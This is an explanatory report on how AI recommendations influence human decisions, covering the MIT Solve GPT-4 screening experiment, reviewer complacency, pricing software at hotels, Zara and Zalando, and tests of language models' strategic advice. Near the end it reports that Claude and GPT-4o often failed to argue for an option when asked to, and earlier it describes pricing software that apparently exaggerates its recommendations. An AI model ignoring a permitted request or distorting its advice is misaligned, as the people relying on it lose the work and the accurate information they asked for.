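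A proposal had to meet five criteria. Three were largely factual: whether it had reached the prototype stage, addressed the competition's question and used technology. The other two required judgment: whether it was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. GPT-4 assessed each criterion after seeing examples of proposals that MIT Solve had passed or rejected the year before. The researchers counted a criterion as met only if GPT-4 scored it at least 75 percent, a threshold they describe as somewhat arbitrary. By this rule, GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48 proposals.

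The table shows how often evaluators' decisions matched the AI's verdict. In the "No AI" column, evaluators had not seen the verdict.

| AI's verdict | No AI | Verdict alone | Verdict with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a judgment criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

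Showing evaluators only the AI's verdict raised their agreement with it by 19 percentage points. The increase was 10 points when the AI recommended passing a proposal and 22 when it recommended rejecting one. With written reasons, the increase for rejections was 27 points. Overall, evaluators passed 68 percent of proposals without AI, 62 percent with the verdict and 57 percent with the verdict and reasons. The AI therefore reduced the number of options. MIT Solve partly wanted this, because it aimed to eliminate more than half of the proposals at this stage and its evaluators were too lenient to do so.

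The AI removed more proposals than it rescued mainly because it was stricter than the evaluators. The stronger effect of its rejections does not show that people find an AI's "no" more convincing than its "yes". Evaluators working without AI already agreed with 78 percent of its passes, which left few of those decisions to change. Assuming that seeing a verdict never turned anyone against it, the AI's passes changed 45 percent of the decisions that would have gone the other way (10 of every 22). Its rejections changed 35 percent (22 of every 62), or 44 percent (27 of every 62) when they came with written reasons.

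When the AI rejected a proposal on a judgment criterion, where evaluators had no facts to check, agreement with the AI was almost 12 points higher if it gave written reasons than if it gave only a verdict. MIT Solve's own experts were as susceptible to these rejections as the students were. Written reasons made no significant difference when the AI passed a proposal or rejected it on a factual criterion.

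Reading the model's explanations may also have used up time that evaluators needed for checking. The explanations ran to about 200 words, which takes most people close to a minute to read, and evaluators had only two and a half minutes. GPT-4 also generated the explanations as it does any other text, rather than recording how it had reached its verdict, so they could sound plausible even when the verdict was wrong.

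### Whether the shortlist got better

No one could know which of the 48 proposals deserved to pass, so the researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with outside experts' ratings of all 48, as Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, explains in an interview in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. Proposals that evaluators passed with AI help tended to get higher ratings than those that evaluators passed alone.

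A stricter evaluator can raise the average rating of accepted proposals without better judgment, simply by rejecting borderline ones. But strictness alone would also raise the average rating of rejected proposals, because the borderline ones are better than the others rejected. Ayoubi says that the rejected proposals tended to get lower ratings, which suggests that the AI helped evaluators tell strong proposals from weak ones.

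The benefit of the AI's verdict alone appears in every account of the experiment. The accounts differ about the written reasons:

- The earlier working paper reports that evaluators who saw only the verdict chose better proposals than both the unaided group and the group that saw reasons.
- The 2025 conference paper reports that both AI groups did better than the unaided group, and that reasons brought no further gain.
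- A newer version, which Wright (2026) describes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, again reports that the verdict alone improved decisions and that the verdict with reasons did not.

The data come from the same 48 proposals each time, so the differences must come from the analysis or the measure of quality. Both AI groups saw the same verdicts, and the evidence consistently shows no additional benefit from giving reasons. It is less certain whether the reasons cancelled the benefit of the verdict.

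*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive a language model's explanations were. The explanations did not meaningfully change people's accuracy compared with seeing the prediction alone. In exploratory analyses, the more persuasive explanations seemed to make people slower and less able to tell the model's right predictions from its wrong ones.

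Lane and colleagues also warn that written reasons may lead evaluators to reject promising, unconventional proposals. Their most striking evidence comes from proposals that the AI rejected but the experts rated highly. Ayoubi says that evaluators overrode the AI's verdict on these 80 percent of the time when they saw only the verdict, but 40 percent of the time when they also saw its reasons. The reasons therefore caused evaluators to reject good proposals that they would otherwise have kept in the competition.

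These percentages must be based on few proposals, since the AI rejected only 28 and the experts presumably agreed with many of those rejections. About 21 evaluators judged each proposal under each condition, so the figure for any one proposal is fairly precise. But the results don't show how the reasons would affect other proposals, and two or three unusual cases could account for much of the drop. The benchmark also came from a small panel of four experts, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a vendor's summary of the newer version.

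The evidence that the lost proposals were unconventional is weaker still. High ratings show that experts liked a proposal, but not that it was unusual. Experts may even undervalue the most original ideas, in which case their ratings would miss the losses that worry the researchers. The conference paper rightly says only that the evidence "suggests" such a loss. A proper test would require a separate measure of how unusual each proposal was and, ideally, data on what became of the ventures.

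### Why better AI can make reviewers less careful

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an older field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, suggests that buying a more accurate AI system to solve these problems can backfire. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications, and randomly gave some recruiters a better AI system and others a worse one. The recruiters with the better system assessed the applications less accurately. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically, while those with the worse system stayed alert and learned when to disagree.

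Reviewers have less reason to check an AI's recommendations as it makes fewer errors. Suppose each check takes five minutes. If one recommendation in five is wrong, a careful reviewer finds an error about every 25 minutes. If one in fifty is wrong, finding an error takes more than four hours, and most people will stop looking long before that. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who similarly conclude that as AI becomes more reliable, it becomes harder and more expensive for employers to pay or persuade people to review it carefully.

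When people check a more accurate AI less carefully, the overall result can get better or worse, depending on how many errors remain after review. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 100 decisions and an alert reviewer catches 16, leaving 4. If a better AI makes 8 errors but a complacent reviewer catches only 2, 6 remain, which is worse for the company. If the better AI makes only 3 errors, the company gains even if the reviewer catches none. Dell'Acqua's experiment dates from before ChatGPT, and the systems his recruiters used were wrong often enough to make checking worthwhile. Current systems may be so much better at some screening tasks that complacency does little harm, but a company can only find out by measuring the errors that remain.

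### Why wrongly rejected options are hard to find

If evaluators pass a weak proposal at the screening stage, someone will examine it more closely at the next stage and can still reject it, but nobody looks again at a strong proposal they reject. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) describes early screening as a way to reduce reviewers' workload while preserving access to expert judgment, but a wrongly rejected proposal loses that access.

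A company can therefore lose more good options while its records appear to improve. Suppose it receives 1,000 proposals, 100 of which would succeed, and tries every proposal that passes.

| | Screening without AI | Screening with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that pass | 500 | 300 |
| Successes among them | 70 | 55 |
| Success rate | 14% | 18% |
| Successful proposals rejected | 30 | 45 |

The company's records contain only the first three rows, which seem to show that the AI improved screening. The last row is missing because the company never tried the rejected proposals. The AI might still be worth using, since the company tried 200 fewer proposals and gave up only 15 successes, but the company cannot weigh the savings against a loss it does not know about.

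More experience won't correct the problem if the system learns only from past screening decisions. In the MIT Solve experiment, the examples given to GPT-4 showed which proposals the organization had passed or rejected the year before, but not which ones would have worked. If earlier evaluators had wrongly rejected a certain kind of proposal, the examples would have led the model to reject it too, and the next year's decisions would have seemed to confirm that those rejections were right.

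Companies can reduce this blind spot by reviewing a sample of rejected options. MIT Solve did so after it began using an AI tool in its regular screening, where the tool passed some proposals, rejected others and sent the rest to staff. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that people reviewed 80 of the proposals the tool had passed or rejected, and agreed with it on 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed a proposal that people would have rejected, which a later stage can correct. In the other two, it had rejected a proposal that people would have passed. On a second look, the staff judged that the tool had been right about one of these, and that the other should have passed but would not have reached the semifinals.

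This is reassuring, but a small audit can miss many losses. In the example in the table, the AI rejects 700 proposals, of which 45 would have succeeded. A random sample of 50 would contain about three of these. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, finding three is compatible with a total anywhere between about 9 and 116. The company would know that it was losing some good proposals, but not whether the number was trivial or larger than the 55 successes it had kept. The estimate also assumes that the expert reviewers can recognize a future success, since the audit uses their opinions in place of the missing outcomes.

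MIT Solve's review also found that the AI's verdicts were more reliable than its reasons. When the tool and the staff both rejected a proposal, the staff thought at least one of the tool's reasons was wrong 53 percent of the time. Evaluators who test a verdict by reading the reasons would therefore often be checking the less reliable part of the output.

The organization is now considering stricter thresholds, so that the tool would automatically reject more of the weaker proposals. This is partly because only 3 percent of the proposals that the tool sent to staff reached the semifinals, and under 1 percent went further. The organization knows this because people read those proposals. Once the tool rejects such proposals automatically, the organization will no longer learn how many could have advanced, unless it keeps sending a random share to staff. At this stage, that would take only some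 reading time. A company would have to go ahead with a rejected acquisition or factory to learn its real outcome.

Losses at the earlier stages are even harder to detect. A rejected proposal remains on file, and a venture fund can track a start-up it turned down. But when a team adopts a chatbot's framing of a problem, or ten managers receive the same suggestion, there is no record of the ideas they would otherwise have had. Researchers can only estimate what is missing by giving the same problem to comparable teams with and without AI and comparing everything the teams consider, including the options they discard.

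## Company records of accepted and overridden recommendations

Researchers had to run an experiment at MIT Solve to learn how AI advice changed evaluators' decisions. A company that uses a decision-support system to set prices or order stock routinely collects much of the same kind of information. The software logs every recommendation, the manager's response and, within days or weeks, the resulting sales. Because managers make the same kind of decision thousands of times, researchers can measure adherence precisely and can often tell whether overrides improved results.

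Some findings from these records should also apply to rare strategic choices, because in both settings managers are short of time, may have to justify their decisions, and can often leave things as they are, for example by keeping last year's budget. The effect sizes are much less likely to apply. A hotel manager receives so many price recommendations that a few seconds of effort on each one adds up, whereas a few seconds would not matter to a board deciding on an acquisition. Pricing managers also see results quickly enough to learn where the software goes wrong. Boards seldom do, so good overrides in pricing are only weak evidence that executives should override AI advice on strategy.

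### Why hotel managers ignore most recommendations

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studies nine hotels that bought price recommendations from a software company. The data cover about 14 months and include almost 6 million daily observations of prices and recommendations, along with about 60,000 bookings. The hotels were small, with around 50 rooms each. None was next to another client of the software company, which reduced the risk that shared software was pushing up local prices.

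The software changed its recommendation for a given room and arrival date about once a week, but managers changed the price only about once every five weeks. If the recommendation had not moved since the manager's last change, the chance of a new price on a given day was below 1 percent. If it had moved by more than 10 percent, the chance was above 11 percent. When the previous price change had matched the recommendation, managers copied the recommendation exactly in 84 percent of their next changes, and in 95 percent after a large move. Across all price changes, they copied it about two-thirds of the time.

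A researcher who looked only at price changes would therefore conclude that these managers follow the software closely, but one who counted how many new recommendations led to a new price would conclude that they mostly ignore it.

Garcia and colleagues attribute both patterns to the effort of changing a price. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, whereas setting a different price means opening another screen and typing it in. In their model, the profit lost to a wrong price grows with the square of the error, so a price that is €10 off costs a hotel 100 times as much as one that is €1 off. A busy manager can sensibly ignore small changes in the recommendation and review the price only after a large one.

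The software company would like managers to respond to its recommendations more often, because it advertises its clients' revenue gains to win new customers and bears none of the effort of responding. It can encourage them by exaggerating the recommendations. Suppose the data imply that the best price for a room has risen from €100 to €110. If the company multiplies such changes by 1.2, the manager sees €112 and is more likely to respond. A manager who copies this figure charges €2 too much, while one who expects exaggeration and sets the price by hand will raise it by less than €12. In the hotels' records, prices that managers set by hand moved by only about 0.72 percent for every 1 percent change in the recommendation.

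On its own, this response would suggest that the software exaggerated changes by a factor of about 1.39 (1 divided by 0.72). The researchers' estimate is lower, at 1.2, because they reason that managers mostly set a price by hand when they know something that contradicts the recommendation. This also weakens the link between the recommended price and the one managers set.

The table shows how much of the expected loss from wrong prices each arrangement would avoid, compared with never changing prices. The ranges cover the nine hotels.

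| Who sets the price | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|
| Managers with recommendations, after subtracting the cost of their effort | Under 2% |
| Managers with recommendations, ignoring the cost of their effort | 1–3% |
| The algorithm, still exaggerating | 4–33% |
| The algorithm, without exaggeration | 4–36% |

Slow reactions cost the hotels far more than distorted advice. About 80 percent of the gain from letting the algorithm set prices comes from more frequent changes, and only about 10 percent from ending the exaggeration. In the example, leaving the price at €100 when it should be €110 is an error of €10, while copying the exaggerated €112 is an error of €2. Since losses grow with the square of the error, copying the exaggerated price removes 96 percent of the loss from leaving the price at €100.

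Even the algorithm's prices would leave most of the loss, because the best price depends heavily on local knowledge, such as whether the hotel's chef is on leave. An estimated 64 to 96 percent of the variation in the best price depends on information that only the manager could supply. In the model, the algorithm still does better than managers because they so rarely take the time to use what they know.

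These estimates depend heavily on the model. The researchers had no access to the software's code and never observed the best price, so they inferred the exaggeration by assuming that managers judge it correctly and that the software company chooses the amount that maximizes the hotels' profits. But managers who adjusted too little from the old price would also produce a response of about 0.72, even if the software did not exaggerate.

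The University of Salzburg's *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers* suggests that the same incentive to exaggerate may exist wherever users can fall back on a default, including in medicine and the courts. A vendor of planning software might also have this incentive if clients renew only when they can point to decisions the software changed.

### Telling inertia from anchoring

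A manager may keep an old price or copy a recommendation to save effort, which can look like anchoring. Keeping the old price takes no clicks, and copying the recommendation takes one.

Suppose ten rooms cost €100 each and the software recommends €110 for all of them. One manager has time to review only three, accepts €110 for those and leaves the other seven at €100. Another reviews all ten and sets each price at €103. The average price is €103 in both cases, so the average weight of advice is 0.3. But only the second manager moved each price part of the way to the recommendation, as Tversky and Kahneman's insufficient adjustment would predict. The first accepted the recommendation in full for every room they reviewed.

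Researchers therefore need records of individual decisions rather than averages. In the hotels, managers rarely made very small price changes and usually copied the recommendation in full, which is better explained by the effort of changing a price than by anchoring on the old one. The prices they set by hand are harder to interpret, because moving only part of the way to the recommendation could reflect anchoring, distrust of the software or local knowledge.

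An experiment could help show why managers keep old prices. A hotel could require managers to type in a price for certain rooms every week, so that keeping the old price took as much effort as changing it. If prices then moved much closer to the recommendations, the effort of changing them had been the main obstacle. The hotel could also hide the old price for half of these rooms, chosen at random. If managers stayed closer to the old price when they could see it, effort could not be the reason. The reason could be anchoring, although the old price might also carry useful information. A company could run a similar test on its budget by asking some departments to confirm or change last year's figure and others to fill in an empty form.

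### Why Zara's managers departed from the software

Managers may also override a recommendation because they are pursuing a different goal. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) examined 374,366 price decisions from seven clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara between 2010 and 2013. In each country, one manager decides every week how far to cut the prices of clothes left over from the season.

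Before Zara introduced the software, managers usually cut a price if the stock would otherwise outlast the sale. They also liked to merge groups of clothes at the same price, which left them with fewer decisions. The software recommended the prices with the highest predicted revenue, even if some clothes would remain unsold. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8 percent. Managers' bonuses depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily, but they often did not. The table shows their decisions in the winter 2010 sale.

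| Manager's decision | Countries with Zara's own stores | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, while the median decision was to cut it by 20 percent. Managers were also more likely to override the software when stock was selling slowly, by about one percentage point for each extra week that the stock would last. Both patterns suggest that managers were still trying to clear their stock. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca argue that unsold clothes are more visible than lost revenue, and that the software's screen still displayed the old stock figures prominently.

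A heavier workload had opposite effects on the two groups of managers. For each additional price to set within a product group, managers of Zara's own stores were 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the software, while franchise managers were 1.5 percentage points less likely to. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the own-store managers, who all worked at headquarters, felt they had to prove themselves in front of their peers, and that franchise managers found it easier to leave a complicated problem to the software.

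Zara then changed the screen twice to draw attention to revenue. In summer 2011, it began to show the sale's revenue so far as a percentage of the initial stock's value at full price. This had no significant effect on adherence. In summer 2012, it added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, which gave managers a comparison for the current figure. Adherence among franchise managers then rose by 9 to 10 points relative to managers of Zara's own stores.

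The evidence for this effect is only suggestive. Zara changed the screen for everyone at once, so the researchers had to use the own-store managers as a comparison group, although these managers had helped improve the software. Adherence rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had followed the software least and fell 5 points among those who had followed it most. Part of this narrowing would probably have happened anyway, because people with unusually high or low figures in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

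Zara's adherence figures could also overstate or understate the software's influence, because nobody recorded the price a manager had in mind before seeing the recommendation. Some managers may have already agreed with the recommendation, while others may have moved toward it without accepting it. For example, if a manager planning a 40 percent cut sees a recommendation of no change and settles on 20 percent, the records show an override even though the software moved the manager halfway to the recommendation.

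### When overrides helped and when they hurt

A company can test whether overrides increase profit by allowing some and blocking others. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. Allowing merchants to override the software reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall, but overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that the software has little sales history for newer products, so the merchants' own knowledge is more useful.

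This supports human judgment in strategic choices more than the overall result does, because a new market or technology also offers little data. But the merchants had presumably seen many earlier products succeed or fail, and few executives have that much experience with acquisitions.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two larger experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where three of the four researchers worked. Zalando's algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and that discount applies unless a manager changes it. Managers can only lower prices, and they choose one discount for all countries. Their overrides covered about 7 percent of daily prices but 15 percent of revenue.

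In the first experiment, the researchers took the half of the managers' overrides that Zalando's own forecasts ranked as least profitable, and blocked some of them at random. The managers did not know about the experiment, so they could not change their behavior in response. In the second experiment, the researchers blocked all overrides on randomly chosen products. The table shows how blocking affected products that managers had tried to override.

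| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides eligible for blocking | Worse half by forecast | All |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Number of items sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

The profit gain of 237 percent applies only to products with overrides that the company already expected to do badly, so it does not mean that Zalando could triple its profits by ignoring its managers. The combined profit on these products was probably also close to zero to begin with, since some made money and others lost it, and that would make even a modest gain large in percentage terms.

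The second experiment gives a fairer picture of overrides in general. Their average effect on profit was unclear because good and bad ones offset each other. Blocking the half with the better forecasts reduced profit, while blocking the rest seemed to raise it, although the increase was not statistically significant. Zalando could therefore do better by using its forecasts to decide which overrides to accept than by accepting or blocking all of them.

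Both experiments were short for evaluating decisions about clearing stock. A manager who cuts the price of a winter coat in January gives up profit now to avoid a larger loss in March. If the profit figures did not fully count the cost of leftover stock, two weeks of data would make the manager's price cut look worse than it was.

### Why managers follow advice too little and laboratory participants too much

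Employees often override recommendations from company software. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite an electronics company whose experts were still overriding an inventory tool more than 80 percent of the time after a year. Laboratory participants, by contrast, often accept wrong answers from an AI. Part of the difference comes from the quality of the advice, because researchers plant errors in the advice they give participants, while companies tend to keep software that performed well in a pilot.

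**Defaults.** If managers do nothing, the hotels keep their old prices, which counts as rejecting the recommendation, while Zalando uses the algorithm's price. Most laboratory experiments require participants to answer, and copying the AI's answer is often easiest. People may be choosing the easiest option in all three settings. If so, a company could greatly change how often people follow recommendations by changing what happens when nobody acts. An AI-written draft budget that takes effect unless someone objects would probably have far more influence than the same figures in an appendix.

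Managers have knowledge that the software lacks, which is why some overrides at Zalando and the car-parts retailer increased profit. Laboratory participants rarely have such knowledge. But experts can overestimate what they know, and a low adherence rate is not enough to determine whether they did.

**Experience with the software.** People who use a tool every week will eventually see it fail and may then trust it too little, but the evidence on this is mixed. At Zara, managers' adherence was about 1.3 points higher for each earlier sale in which they had used the software, in the researchers' simplest comparison. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in a laboratory pricing game with 300 participants. They used an algorithm less as they gained experience, although they were more willing to use it if they could override it.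 They may have had a good reason to use it less, because the algorithm kept prices high as long as a competitor did the same, so a participant could win customers by overriding it and charging less.

**Accountability.** A hotel manager takes the blame for a bad price even if the software recommended it. As Garcia and colleagues point out, the effects of bad pricing advice are hard to separate from those of bad management, so the software's designer largely escapes responsibility. People who will be blamed either way may prefer to rely on their own judgment. But if a company asks managers to justify only their overrides, following the software becomes safer for them.

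Requiring a written justification also makes overriding take more effort, which should discourage careless overrides. It may discourage good ones too, especially when a manager's reason is a hunch about fashion that is hard to put into words. At Zalando, a second group of managers approved overrides in batches of up to thousands of products and checked only whether the overall level of discounts fitted the country's plan. This made overriding easy, so managers made many harmful overrides along with the useful ones.

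### Why reliable AI makes careful review more expensive

Bastani and Cachon's conclusion that more reliable AI makes careful review more expensive follows from how companies pay for good decisions. Suppose a company pays a reviewer for every decision that turns out to be right, and the reviewer values the effort of checking a recommendation at €2. A reviewer who checks nothing still gets paid whenever the AI is right. The payment therefore has to be large enough that checking raises the reviewer's expected pay by at least €2, and it has to grow as the AI becomes more reliable, because checking then catches fewer errors.

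| | AI wrong 20% of the time | AI wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of payment from checking | 20 points | 1 point |
| Lowest payment that makes checking worthwhile for the reviewer | €10 | €200 |
| Expected loss without checking, if an error costs €5,000 | €1,000 | €50 |

The example assumes that a reviewer who checks will find every error. With the less reliable AI, the company pays €10 to avoid an expected loss of €1,000. With the more reliable one, checking would still be worth far more than the €2 of effort it takes, but the company would have to pay €200 to prevent a loss of €50, so it will probably accept the errors.

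The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists other possible responses, such as delaying adoption of a better AI or choosing a less reliable one that keeps people alert. A more attractive option is to have people check only the cases where the AI is likely to fail, which works if they can recognize those cases. The company could also plant errors and pay reviewers for finding them, so that reviewers have something to find even when the AI is nearly always right.

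This argument is theoretical and leaves out people who check carefully because they take pride in their work. But the problem may be worse for strategic choices than the example suggests, because a reviewer of investment plans might have to wait five years to learn whether a decision was right, and may have left the company by then.

### When advice passes through a person

Human review can increase the influence of an AI's advice without improving the advice. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied this in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* at a large German savings bank that was considering offering customers investments in personal loans. An AI produced investment advice, and bankers had the final say over what to recommend. The bankers changed the advice significantly, but its average quality stayed about the same.

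The researchers then gave customers visiting a branch money to invest. Each customer made an initial choice, received advice, and then made a final choice. One group received advice from the AI alone, and another from a banker working with the AI. A third group also received a banker's AI-assisted advice but wasn't told about the AI. Customers followed the bankers' advice more closely than the AI's, especially for riskier loans, and earned more as a result. Knowing about the AI's role made no significant difference.

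In a follow-up online experiment, the researchers found no evidence that people followed the advice because they thought a banker had made it more accurate. People seemed to feel more comfortable trusting advice when a person was involved. The banker's involvement made customers more likely to follow the advice without improving it. This did no harm because customers had been giving the AI's advice too little weight, but if the advice had been bad, it would have cost them money. A planning department that checks a chatbot's ranking and presents it under its own name might also make a board more willing to follow it, whether or not the checking improved the ranking.

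Advisers may also change their advice if they expect their client to ask an AI. Liu and Sinchaisri model an adviser that can predict what a chatbot will recommend but not whether the client will consult it. The adviser could be a human expert or a company's own software. In their model, the adviser's best response is to shift its recommendation away from the chatbot's.

Suppose a manager and an adviser both expect sales of 100,000 units, and the adviser knows that a popular chatbot will forecast 130,000. The manager has a 50 percent chance of consulting the chatbot and gives equal weight to every forecast, including their own. The adviser should recommend about 90,800 units, according to the model's formula.

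| | Manager's plan with the chatbot | Manager's plan without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser recommends 100,000 | 110,000 | 100,000 |
| Adviser recommends 90,800 | 106,900 | 95,400 |

If the adviser is right about sales, counteracting the chatbot reduces the larger error but makes the plan wrong whether or not the manager consults the chatbot. The adviser still prefers this because the model, like that of Garcia and colleagues, measures losses by the square of the error. If the manager were certain to consult the chatbot, the adviser could recommend 70,000 and bring the plan to exactly 100,000. Because the manager might not consult it, no recommendation makes the plan right in both cases.

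The adviser also counteracts the chatbot's influence most when the manager trusts the chatbot moderately. There is little to correct if the manager barely trusts it, and no reasonable recommendation can offset its influence if the manager trusts it almost completely.

In the model, the manager takes the adviser's figure at face value. A manager who discovered the practice might stop trusting the adviser, or correct for it as the hotel managers are supposed to do. In part of their forecasting experiment, Liu and Sinchaisri tested a simple version in which the company system's forecast and the chatbot's were wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. The average error was 24.9 with this adjusted advice and 30.3 with ordinary advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also used the correct answers to construct the adjusted advice, which a real adviser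 could not do.

Counteracting advice would also make a company's records misleading. In the chatbot example, the log would show that the manager began at 100,000 units, received a recommendation of 90,800 and then planned for 106,900. The manager gave the adviser's recommendation as much weight as their own forecast, but the weight of advice would be −0.75, as if they had rejected it.

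## Tests of what language models recommend

Pricing software does one narrow job, so a manager with a strategic question is more likely to ask a general chatbot. Company logs don't show what the chatbot would have recommended if the question had been slightly different. Researchers can find out by giving a language model the same decision many times and changing one detail at a time, such as the industry or the order of the options. They need many runs because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A model that picks an option half the time in the long run can easily pick it in 36 to 64 percent of 50 runs.

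These tests cost little to run, and a model in a new conversation has no memory of the last one, so researchers can repeat a question many times, which they could not do with an executive. But the results show only which options a model tends to recommend, not whether anyone follows the advice.

### Which strategies models recommend

The best-known test of this kind is by Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, an article in Harvard Business Review. They asked seven models to choose between two strategies in each of seven common dilemmas:

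- explore new markets or get more out of the existing business
- centralize decisions or decentralize them
- favor short-term or long-term performance
- compete with rivals or collaborate with them
- innovate radically or incrementally
- differentiate the product or "commoditize" it, meaning compete on cost with a standardized one
- automate work or use technology to augment the workers

ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Mistral and GPT-5 (accessed directly) each answered every question 50 times. ChatGPT and GPT-5 both come from OpenAI and are probably closely related. On most of the dilemmas, nearly all the models leaned the same way, overwhelmingly recommending differentiation, augmentation and the long term. They disagreed substantially only on whether to explore new markets or exploit existing ones, where ChatGPT favored exploring.

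The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials on ChatGPT with different prompts. They reversed the options, told the model it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, and promised it a reward for success. On differentiation and augmentation, no prompt change reduced the share of answers that followed the usual leaning by as much as 2 percent. On the other five dilemmas, changing the prompt shifted the answers by about 22 percent on average, sometimes toward the usual leaning and sometimes away from it.

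Much of that movement came from the order of the options. Reversing the order made the usual answer 19 percent less likely. Suppose a model recommends collaboration 90 percent of the time when it comes first and 71 percent when it comes second. The model recommends collaboration about 80 percent of the time over both orders, but a test that always listed it first would exaggerate this preference. If the two figures were 60 and 41 percent, the order would determine which strategy the model usually recommended.

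*Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) reviews earlier work that found order effects in financial choices too. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that models choosing repeatedly between options turned small order effects into stable preferences. A manager who asks three times and gets the same answer may take this as a sign that it is right, when it could come from the order in which the manager typed the options.

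In another set of more than 15,000 trials, Romasanta and colleagues varied the company. They used multinationals, tech startups, banks, healthcare organizations and nonprofits, with descriptions ranging from a phrase to a detailed account. Adding context changed the share of answers that followed the leaning by only 11 percent on average, again raising it in some cases and lowering it in others.

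### Whether the leanings are a bias

Good advice need not be split evenly between two strategies, although Romasanta and colleagues expected a neutral model's answers to fall near 50 percent. If differentiation is the better strategy for 70 percent of companies, an adviser who knows nothing about a company will be right most often by recommending it every time. Giving the same answer every time to a question without context is therefore not evidence of bias.

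The trials with context are more informative, because good advice should depend on a company's circumstances. But an adviser can't tell whether a company should differentiate just from knowing that it is a bank or a startup. A stronger test would describe companies whose circumstances clearly favor the unfashionable option, such as a cement maker with the lowest costs in its region, and count how often the model recommended that option.

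The wording of the options may also have influenced the models' choices. The article describes commoditization as accepting "price-taker status" and the short-term option as securing quarterly earnings to satisfy the stock market. If the prompts used similar language, few human strategists would have chosen those options either. The researchers point out that Walmart and Costco succeeded through low costs, but "cost leadership" is a more attractive description of that strategy than "commoditization". The researchers did not put the same questions to managers or consultants, so the results do not show that the models follow fashion more than people do. Fortune (2026) concluded that AI advice "may not be worth taking", which goes further than the evidence.

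When ChatGPT did not have to pick one option, it frequently recommended both. The researchers call this the "hybrid trap" because strategy scholars have long warned that a company pursuing both low cost and differentiation may achieve neither. Recommending both could also be a reasonable hedge when there is too little information to choose, though a real adviser would ask questions first.

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested how a model's recommendations change when it can get more information. They wrote 30 business scenarios with three ambiguities in each, such as an undefined goal of "broad market adoption". Four models, told to look for exactly three ambiguities per scenario, classified 83 to 96 percent of the ambiguities correctly. Management experts then answered clarifying questions from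 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made recommendations with and without those answers. With the answers, its score for respecting the company's constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53 on a five-point scale. Some of this gain was almost automatic, because the answers stated the constraints explicitly.

In the scenario that the paper presents in full, a company was deciding how to launch an AI companion that made some users emotionally dependent. Gemini recommended "ethical guardrails" both before and after the clarification, and only its reasons and plan became more specific. Across all the scenarios, the answers scored about equally well on ease of implementation, whether or not anyone had resolved the ambiguities. A manager therefore cannot tell from a concrete, practical plan whether it rests on facts the model was given or on the model's assumptions.

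*Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order* reports a small replication, with 240 preregistered runs of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four of the dilemmas. Given specific information about the organization, GPT-4o completely reversed its advice and made the new recommendation more decisively than the first. This suggests that the weak effect of context in the original study may not hold for every model or company description. However, the two studies used different models and contexts, and the replication had only about ten runs for each combination of model, dilemma and prompt.

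As a remedy, Romasanta and colleagues propose asking the model for the strongest possible case for the option it tends to reject. In the replication, however, Claude failed to comply in 75 percent of runs when told directly to argue against the fashionable answer, and GPT-4o failed in 27.5 percent. Claude kept recommending collaboration even when told to argue for aggressive competition. The remedy would therefore work better with some models than with others.

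### How training limits the advice a company can get

Romasanta and colleagues attribute the leanings to the models' training text, in which words such as "collaboration" have pleasant associations and low-cost strategies get little attention. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a conceptual paper in *Strategy Science*, similarly traces models' strengths and weaknesses to how often things appear in their training data. But before selling a model, developers also train it to follow instructions and align with values such as safety and honesty, and this second stage could create leanings of its own.

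Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, studies that possibility. The behavioral feasible set is the range of recommendations that a user can realistically get from a model, given how its vendor trained it. Park assumes that prompts can move a model only a limited distance from its usual answers. He measures the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If a model normally recommends an option with probability p, the smallest distance that would bring it to an even split is:

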